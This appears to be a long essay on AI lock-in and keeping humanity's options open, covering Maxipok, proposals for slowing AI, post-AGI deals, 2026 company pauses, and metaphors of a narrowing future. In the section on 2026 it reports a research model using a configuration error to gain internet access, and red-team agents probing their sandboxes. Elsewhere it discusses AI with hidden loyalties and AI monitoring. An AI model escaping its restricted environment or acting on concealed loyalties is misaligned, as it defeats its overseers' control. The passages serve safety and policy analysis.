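- Perceptions of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. This suggests that extremes are less extreme than they might seem.
- Ten years as good as the best moments of your life seem preferable to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. If so, the best possible experience doesn't seem a thousand times better.

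None of this is strong evidence about minds that people could design. It makes evolutionary sense for pain to be more extreme than pleasure, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute but can't gain anything comparable so quickly. Designed minds might have joys as intense as the worst human pains. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim, which seems right. It is even harder to test on other theories of value. For example, nobody knows how to establish whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

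### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space. If groups that wanted to produce it controlled 30% of the resources and everyone else produced almost nothing of value, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. The share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and people could influence it before settlement begins. MacAskill and Assadi regard this as a general argument against Dichotomy, because it applies to convergence as well.

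A commenter objected that with a very large number of groups, the differences would average out. The objection is partly correct. Suppose a thousand groups of equal size each have an independent 30% chance of choosing valorium. The final share would have about a 95% chance of being between 27% and 33%, so surviving futures would form a tight cluster. But if better moral education raised each group's chance to 33%, the cluster would move up, and the future would be worth a tenth more. Dichotomy requires that no action can do this. Showing that futures fall into two tight clusters is therefore not enough to justify Maxipok if people can move one of the clusters.

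MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy or a continuous range is correct should expect a mixture of the two, which is not dichotomous. In the Strong World Government case, suppose that setting up the government gains 1 point if Dichotomy is true, because later generations will correct its faults, and loses 4 if Dichotomy is false. With credence q in Dichotomy, setting it up is worth q − 4(1 − q). This is positive only if q is above 80%, so thinking that Dichotomy is probably true would not be enough to justify it.

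This changes if more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. If the good futures would then be worth ten times as much, the government would gain 10 points instead of 1, and a credence of 29% would justify it. MacAskill and Assadi accept that some ways of comparing moral theories have this result, especially if valorium exists. But the same method would favour a theory that makes valorium a hundred thousand times better than other uses over one that makes it a thousand times better, unless the first theory was at least a hundred times less likely. A theory with a factor of ten billion would then beat both. The expected value would grow without limit, and the right choice would always depend on the most extreme theory.

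That is a good reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't provide a better method, so the 80% figure isn't secure either. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* sketches three shapes that the distribution of future value might have. The priority would be preventing extinction under one, preventing vast suffering under another, and turning moderately good futures into extremely good ones under the third. Its author had not come across particularly strong arguments for any one shape and thought that judgments about them relied heavily on intuition.

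Maxipok might still be right if only catastrophes had lasting effects, but the mechanisms for lock-in described earlier count against that. MacAskill and Assadi add that this view would support a different rule, maximising the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives, which could include a civilisation of machines that had killed everyone.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The best reply on Bostrom's behalf comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on existential hope. In his Effective Altruism Forum comments, collected on the page *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he objects to calling Maxipok false because a rule of thumb isn't true or false. He thinks people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules they might realistically follow. He also doubts that Bostrom ever held a view as strong as the Dichotomy that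 MacAskill and Assadi attack.

Cotton-Barratt proposes a weaker version that he finds much more plausible. In this version, most lock-ins that predictably move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. They would therefore be existential catastrophes in their own right, even by the stricter of Greaves's suggested thresholds. He allows for exceptions, such as an equal division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but he thinks the weaker claim could still guide many decisions.

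If he is right, a world government that permanently reduced the future's value by exactly 5% would be rare. The permanent loss of moral diversity might look minor at first but turn out to destroy almost all of that value, because nobody would remain to notice what the government had got wrong.

Even if most possible lock-ins are severe, Maxipok is a good guide only when the severe ones cause most of the expected loss, which depends on their probabilities as well as their number. Suppose ten things might be locked in this century. Nine of them each have a 0.1% chance of happening and would destroy 95% of the future's value. The tenth has a 30% chance and would destroy 5%. Nine of the ten are existential catastrophes, so the weaker Dichotomy holds, but together they account for an expected loss of about 0.9%, while the tenth alone accounts for 1.5%.

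Cotton-Barratt also objects that the paper proves exceptions exist without showing how to find them or that looking for them would work better. MacAskill and Assadi suggest attending to "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. That is a lower threshold than catastrophe but much harder to apply, since few people could tell a change of 0.1% from no change at all. Another commenter pointed out that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree about which values to make permanent. These are strong practical points in favour of Maxipok, but they don't justify following it in a case like Strong World Government, where people can already see both the benefit and the permanent loss.

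In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, MacAskill and Assadi say that their argument leaves the absolute value of preventing catastrophe unchanged. The argument gives people a second thing to work on as well.

### Hitting a small target

How much it matters to improve the futures in which humanity survives depends on how good those futures are likely to be. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill says he is close to thinking that humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, but that the surviving futures will on average be less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. If we use 80% and 10%, and count the best feasible future as worth 100, the expected value is 8. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it from 8 to 10. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 would do just as much good, though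 the arithmetic doesn't show which is easier.

The average of 10 could mean that nearly every surviving future is worth about 10, or that one in ten is worth 100 and the others are worth almost nothing. In the second case Dichotomy is true, but there is a 92% chance of ending up in the worthless cluster. Only 20 percentage points of that come from the catastrophes people usually worry about. The other 72 come from futures in which humanity survives and nothing obviously goes wrong. Someone could then accept Dichotomy and still spend most of their time on something other than preventing disasters.

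*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that, without serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes, only a narrow range of the likely futures would capture most of the value that humanity could achieve. *Beyond Maxipok*, an earlier post by Cotton-Barratt, argues that this is because a near-best future requires a great many decisions to go right, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

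Suppose there are twenty such decisions and a single mistake loses most of the value. If each has a 50% chance of going right, the chance of getting them all right is about one in a million. At 90% it is 12%, at 95% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Cotton-Barratt thinks great futures form a cluster because he expects that a process good enough to get most of these decisions right would get nearly all of them right. Outcomes in this example either keep their value or lose most of it, but the chance of a good one rises steadily as people make better decisions.

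"Worthless" is a misleading word for the futures outside that cluster. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a world with only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value need not be barren. It might be the common-sense utopia, full of joy, freedom and discovery, and far better than the present. Calling it nearly worthless makes sense only if value keeps growing as civilisation spreads and improves. Anyone who thinks a happy and free civilisation on one planet would already have most of the value possible will count many more futures as close to the best.

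Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that great futures are not necessarily improbable just because few possible futures are great. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. But engineers can tell when an aeroplane fails to fly and build another, whereas a civilisation might not recognise that it had missed the best futures, and could not try again after a lock-in.

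Having many reachable futures does little good unless somebody can choose among them. If one future in a million is excellent and humanity ends up in one at random, the chance of an excellent future is one in a million. Doubling the number of futures doesn't change that chance if the proportion of excellent ones stays the same.

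## What would it take to keep options open?

To keep options open, someone has to stop others from doing irreversible things, and so gains power over them. Strong World Government is an extreme hypothetical example, in which a world state prevents extinction but makes authoritarian control permanent. Any real proposal therefore has to be judged by which futures it closes off as well as which it protects, who gains power, and whether the arrangement it creates could itself become permanent.

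In *How to Make the Future Better*, the last main essay in *Better Futures*, MacAskill suggests keeping options open by putting expiry dates on major new laws and institutions, delaying decisions about who owns space, preventing autocracy once AGI exists, and slowing the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

### Rules that expire

Under the first proposal, a new law or institution would lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renewed it. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later.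 The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Expiry dates close off few options, and they suit questions that nobody can answer yet, such as which rights AI systems should have. But they give power to whoever is strongest when the date arrives, and MacAskill worries that people might spend huge resources competing for influence before each renewal.

Suppose a law comes up for renewal every 20 years and has a 90% chance of passing each time. It has a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals and almost no chance of surviving a hundred. If the people who benefit from the law use their gains to raise the chance of each renewal to 99%, it has a 90% chance of surviving ten renewals and a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. Expiry dates are a poor idea for some rules, because a law that protects elections would lapse as easily as one that undermines them.

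Delaying decisions about space would keep open many ways of dividing it. The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of that energy could outgrow every rival without fighting. MacAskill suggests rules that take effect only when they are needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. He thinks this requirement might meet little resistance today, because hardly anyone expects rapid settlement soon. However, it would let governments that prefer the status quo block such travel indefinitely.

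### Slowing down without creating a ruler

AI could make coups easier. A leader might have systems that obey only him, build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, or keep the best military and hacking tools for a small group. MacAskill proposes training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting even senior executives' access to it, and having armies buy AI from several suppliers. These measures would spread power among more people. They could still protect a bad government, since an army that can never break the law will defend a ruler who has changed the law in his own favor.

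MacAskill also wants to stop autocracies from dominating the world, perhaps by speeding up AI development in democracies or restricting exports to autocracies. He recognises that this conflicts with slowing AI down, and warns that some of these measures could worsen an arms race. One way to reconcile the two aims is for a country to get so far ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. But he also thinks a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needed its people as workers or soldiers. If the leading country did so, it could use its lead to dominate the world permanently. He therefore prefers that the lead be shared by several companies, a coalition of democracies or a fully global project.

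Rivals could also slow down together. Each would be tempted to cheat, but if each could spy on the other, they could respond to small violations before anyone gained a decisive lead. The United States might promise to limit how much new power generation it built each year, do so, and see whether China followed. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both countries would probably welcome a slowdown, because they could lose their positions if the economy doubled every six months. Their support would make a slowdown more feasible, but it would also benefit people already in power.

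If the United States alone slowed AI development, China would not necessarily take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American progress. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it.

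Delaying releases is the safer way to keep the lead, but it does not slow companies' development of AI for their own use. It would widen the gap between their AI and the AI everyone else has.

### Closing the gates to AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) wants governments to stop companies from building AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies would instead build "Tool AI", systems that people can control. Governments would track and cap the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. They would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties. Security features in AI chips could help enforce the caps. Aguirre thinks enforcement is practical because only a handful of companies make these specialised chips.

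This would keep open futures in which people remain in charge, including those in which they later decide to build AGI. Aguirre says that humanity might eventually make that choice deliberately. *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the same work, argues that waiting is much safer than rushing because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later. People who died in the meantime would miss out, and the chapter acknowledges that slower progress on cures is a real drawback.

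A fixed cap would also weaken over time. Suppose developers learn to get twice as much out of the same computing power each year. After five years, they could stay under the cap and build systems that would take 32 times the capped amount today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, so they would need lasting authority over the industry.

To reduce the risk of concentrated power, Keep The Future Human suggests public and non-profit AI developers, a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. These would spread wealth and good advice more widely, but they would not settle who decides when to lift restrictions on advanced AI. Humanity has no procedure for making that decision collectively, so restrictions meant to be temporary could end in permanent stagnation.

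### A long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have discussed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needed to work out what to aim for before making irreversible choices. In a book review titled *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein writes that MacAskill pictures the future as molten glass, which the present generation should keep fluid for its successors.

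*Better Futures* treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", a state from which society could guide itself towards the best outcomes without yet knowing what they are. In that state, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

If the reflection worked, it would keep more options open than any other proposal here. But someone would have to prevent every group on Earth from launching settlers or building its own superintelligence, perhaps for centuries. Whoever could do that could probably also take over. People would also need a way to end the reflection. If that required near-unanimity, a small minority that liked the status quo could prolong it for ever. If it took only a bare majority, the losing side might permanently lose the futures it cared about.

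A series of short pauses seems safer. MacAskill has suggested that such pauses might add up to a long reflection. After each pause, people could check whether the enforcers were still willing to give up their power.

### Sharing power before anyone knows who will win

Waiting sometimes destroys an option. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this to insuring a house against lightning, which the owner can do only before lightning strikes. Similarly, the United States and China might agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate the other.

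In Forethought's example, each country controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has a 50% chance of winning and controlling 10,000 units, and a 50% chance of being left with 1. Each country values resources logarithmically, so going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore as good as a guaranteed 100 units (√(10,000 × 1)). An equal split would give each country 5,000.

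If a country's chance of winning is p, it values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 10,000<sup>p</sup> units. It will accept an equal split only while p is below about 92%. At 95%, it would want at least 6,310 units. Some split would still benefit both countries, but the weaker one would get a smaller share.

Leaders gain from the deal only because they fear losing. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than an equal split, and they would have no reason to make the deal. A leader who wanted to spread one ideology everywhere might value units this way.

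A deal would prevent either power from taking everything and leave at least two political systems for people to compare. Forethought's claim that voluntary deals of this kind make both parties better off and hurt nobody else is doubtful here, because the two countries would be dividing resources that might otherwise have gone to the rest of the world. Other countries might be no worse off than if one superpower had taken everything, but they would be much worse off than under a treaty that included them.

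A deal also has to restrain a country that later becomes strong enough to break it. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the argument, objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises. The longer paper suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, or jointly build a military run by AI that would enforce the deal against either of them. Its author is unsure whether this would work, but more hopeful than not.

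Better enforcement would make a bad deal harder to correct. An expiry date would help. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But a country that expected to be stronger by the expiry date could race for a better bargaining position.

People might also give away far more than they realise. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit in deals with other individuals, perhaps to 10%.

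### Central control or wide distribution?

Many of these proposals raise the question of who should have access to the most capable AI. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes a conflict between control and distribution. Its author, who says the opinions do not represent OpenAI or Harvard, thinks that measures against one danger can worsen another.

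If only the government and a few trusted companies can use a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, there are fewer potential attackers. But then courts, legislators and journalists have no comparable tool for checking what the government does with its own AI. The government could use AI officials to pursue its opponents, and unlike human officials, they would not leak, resign or blow the whistle. If everyone has access to the model, the public can watch the government much more closely, but terrorists can use it too.

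The balance depends on what the model can do. According to the essay, AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because even a small hospital could afford AI that guards its network day and night. This is less certain for biological weapons. The essay describes restrictions on what models will answer as a way to delay misuse, since freely available models keep improving. Governments could use the delay to screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare to make vaccines faster.

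Here are some invented numbers for the two policies:

| | Central control | Wide distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster from misuse | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a few people gain permanent power | 4% | 1% |

Someone trying to prevent the next disaster would choose central control, but the best way to prevent permanent losses also depends on r, the chance that humanity could never recover from a disaster caused by misuse. If we simply add the risks, central control has a 4% + r × 1% chance of causing a permanent loss and wide distribution has a 1% + r × 10% chance, so distribution is better if r is below one third. A concern for humanity's long-run options could therefore justify accepting a much higher risk of disasters that kill millions of people but leave humanity able to recover. Anyone who uses the argument this way should openly acknowledge that they are accepting this risk.

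Developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, but a government can lift a restriction. This seems to favour starting with restrictions, although the officials who could lift them may benefit from keeping them. A legal power to reverse a policy is therefore little reassurance unless somebody else can use it.

The essay's compromise is to give the public wide access to AI and have AI monitors watch how people use it. A North Korean intelligence officer might not mind a model refusing to help but would worry much more about being detected. The monitors would follow clear rules about what to report, and no human could read the data. This is sensible for models that stay on a company's computers, but it can't cover models that people run on their own. Whoever wrote the monitors' rules could have them report dissidents instead of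 terrorists, so courts or elected bodies would need to oversee the rules.

Even a pause in AI development could concentrate power. The essay warns that checking compliance might require very intrusive inspections, and that a pause could entrench today's leading companies much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. It still argues that a verified pause should be one of the options.

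### What companies did in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, but it does not ask for an immediate pause.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for a slowdown. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, he warned that AI could advance faster than researchers' ability to understand and control it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and leading technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord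 on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord covered how companies would police themselves but did not address which futures should stay open.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September over immediate security concerns. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its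 production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, postponing pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards for safety and alignment, not to an incident. Smaller research projects continued, and he said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

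Amodei also argued that only legislation could make every company comply. He proposed risk assessments before each new training run, independent tests, evaluators embedded in companies, and a regulator that could block dangerous releases. UA.News' *Шість тижнів паузи й «стеля» для надрозуму* (2026), the Ukrainian version of the report, adds that he wants to limit how fast AI can improve itself without people. The tests and assessments mainly address safety. A limit on self-improvement would also give people more time to change course, but the government would gain the power to decide which companies could proceed.

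On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It justified the limits as a way to keep humanity in control of its own future, which is much closer to the argument from lost options than OpenAI's reason for the September pause. Republic World reports that developers could raise the limits as safety techniques improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

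A limit that regulators can raise is less likely to cause permanent stagnation than a fixed ban. But perplexity does not measure whether people could still remove an AI system from their government or army, so they could lose that ability while the model stayed within the limit. Before raising the limit, regulators could have outside evaluators test whether people still have that ability, using trials like the month without AI suggested earlier for a benefits office.

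## Does the image of a narrowing future mislead?

Evaluators can test whether a benefits office still works without AI, but they can't test in the same way whether the future has narrowed. "Narrow" is a metaphor, and people who agree that the future is narrowing may disagree about what is shrinking. Other writers on long-term risk prefer images of cliffs, locks or paths. Each image suits some of the dangers but makes certain mistakes more likely.

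### The widening cone

Futures researchers usually draw the future as a cone. Its point is the present, and it widens because the range of possible futures grows the further ahead one looks. Gall, Vallet and Yannou (2022) compared 14 versions of the cone in *How to visualise futures studies concepts*. All of them show time running in a straight line and a widening range of possibilities, and most also mark some futures as more likely than others.

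The earliest published cone may be in *Alternative World Scenarios for Strategic Planning* (Taylor, 1988), a report by a futurist at the US Army War College. The Army wanted to plan where to station its troops in 2020, and Taylor described four worlds it might face by then. Planners matched these worlds with active forces of 225,000 to 850,000 troops. Taylor credits two Army officers with the idea of the cone in about November 1986. In 1994, Hancock and Bezold combined a cone with an older division of futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferable ones, according to *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017). Voros later added "preposterous" futures, because some people refused even to consider certain ideas.

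Taylor put "wild cards" outside his cone, such as a major war, a natural disaster, a worldwide depression and the Soviet Union becoming a democracy. He also assumed that no scientific breakthrough would give one nation "the ultimate power of intimidation over all others". Such a breakthrough is close to what many people fear from advanced AI, so this early cone excluded it. These exclusions were sensible because Taylor wanted scenarios that planners could use. But they mean that the edge of a cone shows what somebody decided to consider, and actual events can fall outside it.

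A cone that widens is compatible with the claim that the future is narrowing, because someone who draws a cone in 2026 will include far more possible worlds for 2100 than someone who draws one in 2090. Much of that difference would come from people learning things and making decisions in the meantime. Project managers use a similar "cone of uncertainty", which narrows as a project approaches its end. In January, a builder might expect a house to cost between £200,000 and £400,000, and by November between £290,000 and £310,000. The range has shrunk by 90% even though nobody has lost anything. So anyone who says that AI is narrowing the future has to show that it removes futures people could otherwise still have brought about, and not just that people will know more later.

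### Paths, cliffs, locks and valleys

Four other images are common, and they differ in what they imply about probability, value, time and who acts:

| Image | Probability | Value | Time | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening cone | Likelier futures usually lie near the centre | A separate label marks the preferred futures | The range grows with distance | The planner who draws it |
| Narrow path | Most directions lead to failure | The destination is good and everything else is bad | Every step needs care | One traveller |
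| Precipice | Each step carries some risk of a fall | A fall destroys everything | The loss is sudden | Everyone falls together |
| Lock | Nobody leaves without the key | A lock can protect people or imprison them | The door shuts at one moment | Whoever holds the key |
| Ball settling in a valley | Small shocks rarely free the ball, but a large one may | A deep valley can be good or bad | The ball settles gradually | Nobody |

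The image of a narrow path fits the view that a great future requires many decisions to go right. But it also suggests that there is only one good destination and that somebody knows where it is. If there are many good futures, humanity may miss one and still reach another.

The image of a precipice, which gave Ord's book its title, fits extinction best. It fits gradual disempowerment badly, because people might pass the point of no return in a year when nothing dramatic happened. It also can't represent a permanent loss of 5% of humanity's potential, because a person either falls off a cliff or doesn't.

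A lock is a good image for MacAskill's contented dictator, who could free everyone but never will, because a lock has a key that somebody may be holding. However, a lock is either open or shut, so the image can't show the difference between a regime with a 1% chance of falling and one with a 20% chance.

The image of a valley captures such degrees better. In simple physical models, the average time before random shocks free the ball grows exponentially with the depth of the valley. Suppose the ball takes 150 years on average to escape when the valley is five times as deep as a typical shock could lift it. If the valley were twice as deep, the average would be about 22,000 years. This helps explain how modest improvements in a regime's defences might greatly extend its life. But the image leaves out deliberate action, since rulers can strengthen their hold on power and their opponents can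 plan ways to end it.

### Four mistakes the image makes easy

The most common mistake is to assume that fewer outcomes means worse outcomes. The eradication of smallpox removed all the futures in which the disease kept spreading, and hardly anyone regrets losing them. The treaty in the five-outcome example was good for the same reason. "Narrow" sounds bad in everyday speech, as in "narrow-minded", so a listener may assume a narrower future is worse without noticing that the speaker has given no reason to think so.

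A single cone also makes it easy to treat humanity as one chooser. In 2002, Bostrom classed genocide as a local risk because humanity as a whole survives it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that people who commit genocide are trying to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth. Bostrom's classification doesn't imply that genocide matters little, and he needed to distinguish dangers to everyone from dangers to some. But a single cone for the whole species barely narrows when genocide closes every future for the people it destroys. Gall and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, labelling a preferred future with the group that prefers it and that group's reasons. People who talk about narrowing could likewise say whose options are disappearing.

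People can also mistake an improbable future for a closed one. In October 1987, scholars at a Harvard seminar judged the outlines of Taylor's four scenarios plausible. At least two of them still had a Soviet threat in 2020, but the Soviet Union dissolved less than four years after the report came out. Taylor had allowed that a wild card could become plausible at any time. Voros gives the example of the first Moon landing, which people once thought ridiculous, later planned for, and now remember.

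Finally, people may forget that ordinary choices close futures too. When a city builds its railway station on the north bank of a river, it gives up the futures in which the station opened that year on the south bank. Building nothing would also have closed some futures. If two people have a child this year, they will never have the different child they might have had next year. Everyone closes off an enormous number of detailed futures every day, so saying that AI will close off some futures does not distinguish it from ordinary activities. To make the claim interesting, someone has to say which important futures AI would close and how they compare with those that people would have lost anyway.

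### Do metaphors change people's judgement?

These mistakes matter partly because metaphors can affect how people think about policy. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), which reports five experiments about crime in an invented city called Addison.

They first asked 28 people what a city should do about a real virus or a real wild beast. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while those who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and kill or cage it. In the first experiment, 485 students read a report that gave the same crime statistics but described crime either as a beast "preying on" the city or as a virus "infecting" it. Students who read the virus version were more inclined to suggest tackling causes such as poverty and poor education, while those who read the beast version were more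 inclined to suggest catching and jailing criminals.

The other four experiments tested how this worked:

- With 347 people, changing the single word "beast" to "virus" still changed what they suggested.
- With 312 people, the effect disappeared when they thought of a synonym for one of the words beforehand and then read a report that didn't contain it.
- With 185 people, the metaphor affected which of four topics they chose to investigate further, such as the school system or the police force.
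- With 190 people, it had no effect on that choice when it came at the end of the report instead of the beginning.

When asked what had influenced them, people pointed to the statistics, which were the same in both versions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky say that a single metaphor can produce larger differences of opinion about crime than those between Democrats and Republicans. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they report an effect even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

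Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found no such effect in four experiments based on the 2013 study. These were not exact replications. Some people read that crime was simply a "problem", as a neutral comparison. Other versions left out phrases that might have supported the metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two of the experiments, people also gave their views before reading. Reading about crime made them more favourable to enforcement, whichever version they read.

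The first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. They made the fourth experiment large enough to look for one, and it also found no effect.

The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied with two more experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They report that public opinion about crime had shifted, but that the metaphors still influenced people. They also stress the need for carefully controlled materials and up-to-date information about what people already think. The disagreement is unresolved. It seems likely that a metaphor can sometimes change an answer, but the effect is probably small or depends a lot on the wording.

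We can learn only a little from these results about images of narrowing. A beast and a virus each have a familiar remedy, but it isn't obvious what remedy people would associate with a narrowing future. Some might want to slow down and keep their options, while others might think of a closing door and want to hurry through it. Related images suggest other responses, such as stopping at a precipice or finding whoever has the key to a lock. If people do act on these associations, two writers using different images for the same danger could push their readers towards opposite policies.

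The experiments also recorded what people thought just after reading one paragraph. Someone who has worked on AI policy for ten years may not be influenced by a single word, or may have spent those years looking for evidence that fits a favourite image. The experiment in which people chose what to investigate is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, though the participants didn't go on to investigate anything.

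Researchers could test whether the image misleads by describing the same AI policy, with the same probabilities, to at least a thousand people. They could randomly add the image of a narrowing future, a precipice or a lock, or no image. Half the descriptions could involve a treaty that rules out only terrible outcomes. If people who read that the treaty "narrows the future" liked it less than people who read the plain version, the image would have misled them.

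### Do stories about existential risk limit the policies people consider?

Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), think the problem goes beyond single words. They compared a text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. They argue that all three camps treat AI's course as largely fixed, which leaves people with extreme policies. Those who fear extinction push for central control, those who want speed reject regulation, and some who focus on present harms see reform as futile.

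This is a plausible worry, but three texts can't show which policies governments considered or rejected. MIRI also calls for countries to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, which would make no sense if it thought the outcome was fixed. The earlier research that Oldenburg and Papyshev describe is mixed. One study found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Another study, of 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act, found many conflicting views of what AI is and how far the law should go. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that work on present harms influenced the Act, so talk of extinction did not keep those harms out of European law.

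*Endgame Philosophy* makes a related complaint about Bostrom's style, arguing that his lists of disasters "rush the reader toward immediate judgment" and favour heroic experts over public debate and institutions. Someone who believes that humanity is at the edge of a cliff may indeed accept emergency powers that they would otherwise refuse. But "narrowing" is a better image than the precipice in this respect, because a concern for lost options is also one of the best reasons to refuse such powers, which the people who hold them may never give up.

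A defender can also reply that the image may be useful before anyone knows how to measure what it describes. People knew that some days were hotter than others long before they had thermometers. Taylor admitted that his cone did not make forecasts more accurate, and used it to get planners to compare several futures instead of relying on one. Voros uses his cone to choose questions for a group, and finds that asking what "impossible" things might happen sets a very different tone from asking what will happen in the next 12 months. Similarly, someone who thinks about lost options may ask about a bloodless takeover that they would have missed by looking only for disasters.

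That is a good defence of using the image to find questions, but a much weaker defence of using it to answer them. Central control and wide distribution of AI both close off some futures, so someone choosing between them needs to know how likely each kind of permanent loss is.

### Turning the image into a claim

Consider the sentence "AI could lock the future into a single path". "Could" covers any probability above zero, and even a very secure dictatorship might change its technology, its culture and its rulers, so "a single path" is almost certainly false if taken literally. Here is a version that people could argue about more usefully. The numbers are only an illustration:

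There is at least a 5% chance that, by the end of 2050, most of the world's adults will live under governments whose armies, police and tax offices run on AI systems that voters, courts and strikers cannot overrule. If that happens, they and their descendants would have at most a 10% chance of regaining control by 2150, and would have lost at least half of the expected value of their future.

The last part depends heavily on the chance of recovery. Suppose the future is worth 60 to these people if they keep control or regain it by 2150, and 20 if they don't. With a 10% chance of recovery, its expected value is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24, a loss of 60%. With a 25% chance, it is 30, a loss of exactly half. Someone who accepts these values but puts the chance of recovery at 50% should expect a loss of only a third, and so reject the claim.

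Observers in 2050 could count how many people lived under such governments. They could also check whether agencies obeyed when courts ordered them to stop using an AI system, and each case in which an agency obeyed would be evidence against the claim. They could not observe 2150, so they would have to use earlier attempts to regain control to estimate the chance of recovery. No single outcome can show whether 5% was the right probability. But forecasters could make similar predictions about individual countries over five or ten years, and their record would help show how much to trust their forecasts for 2050.
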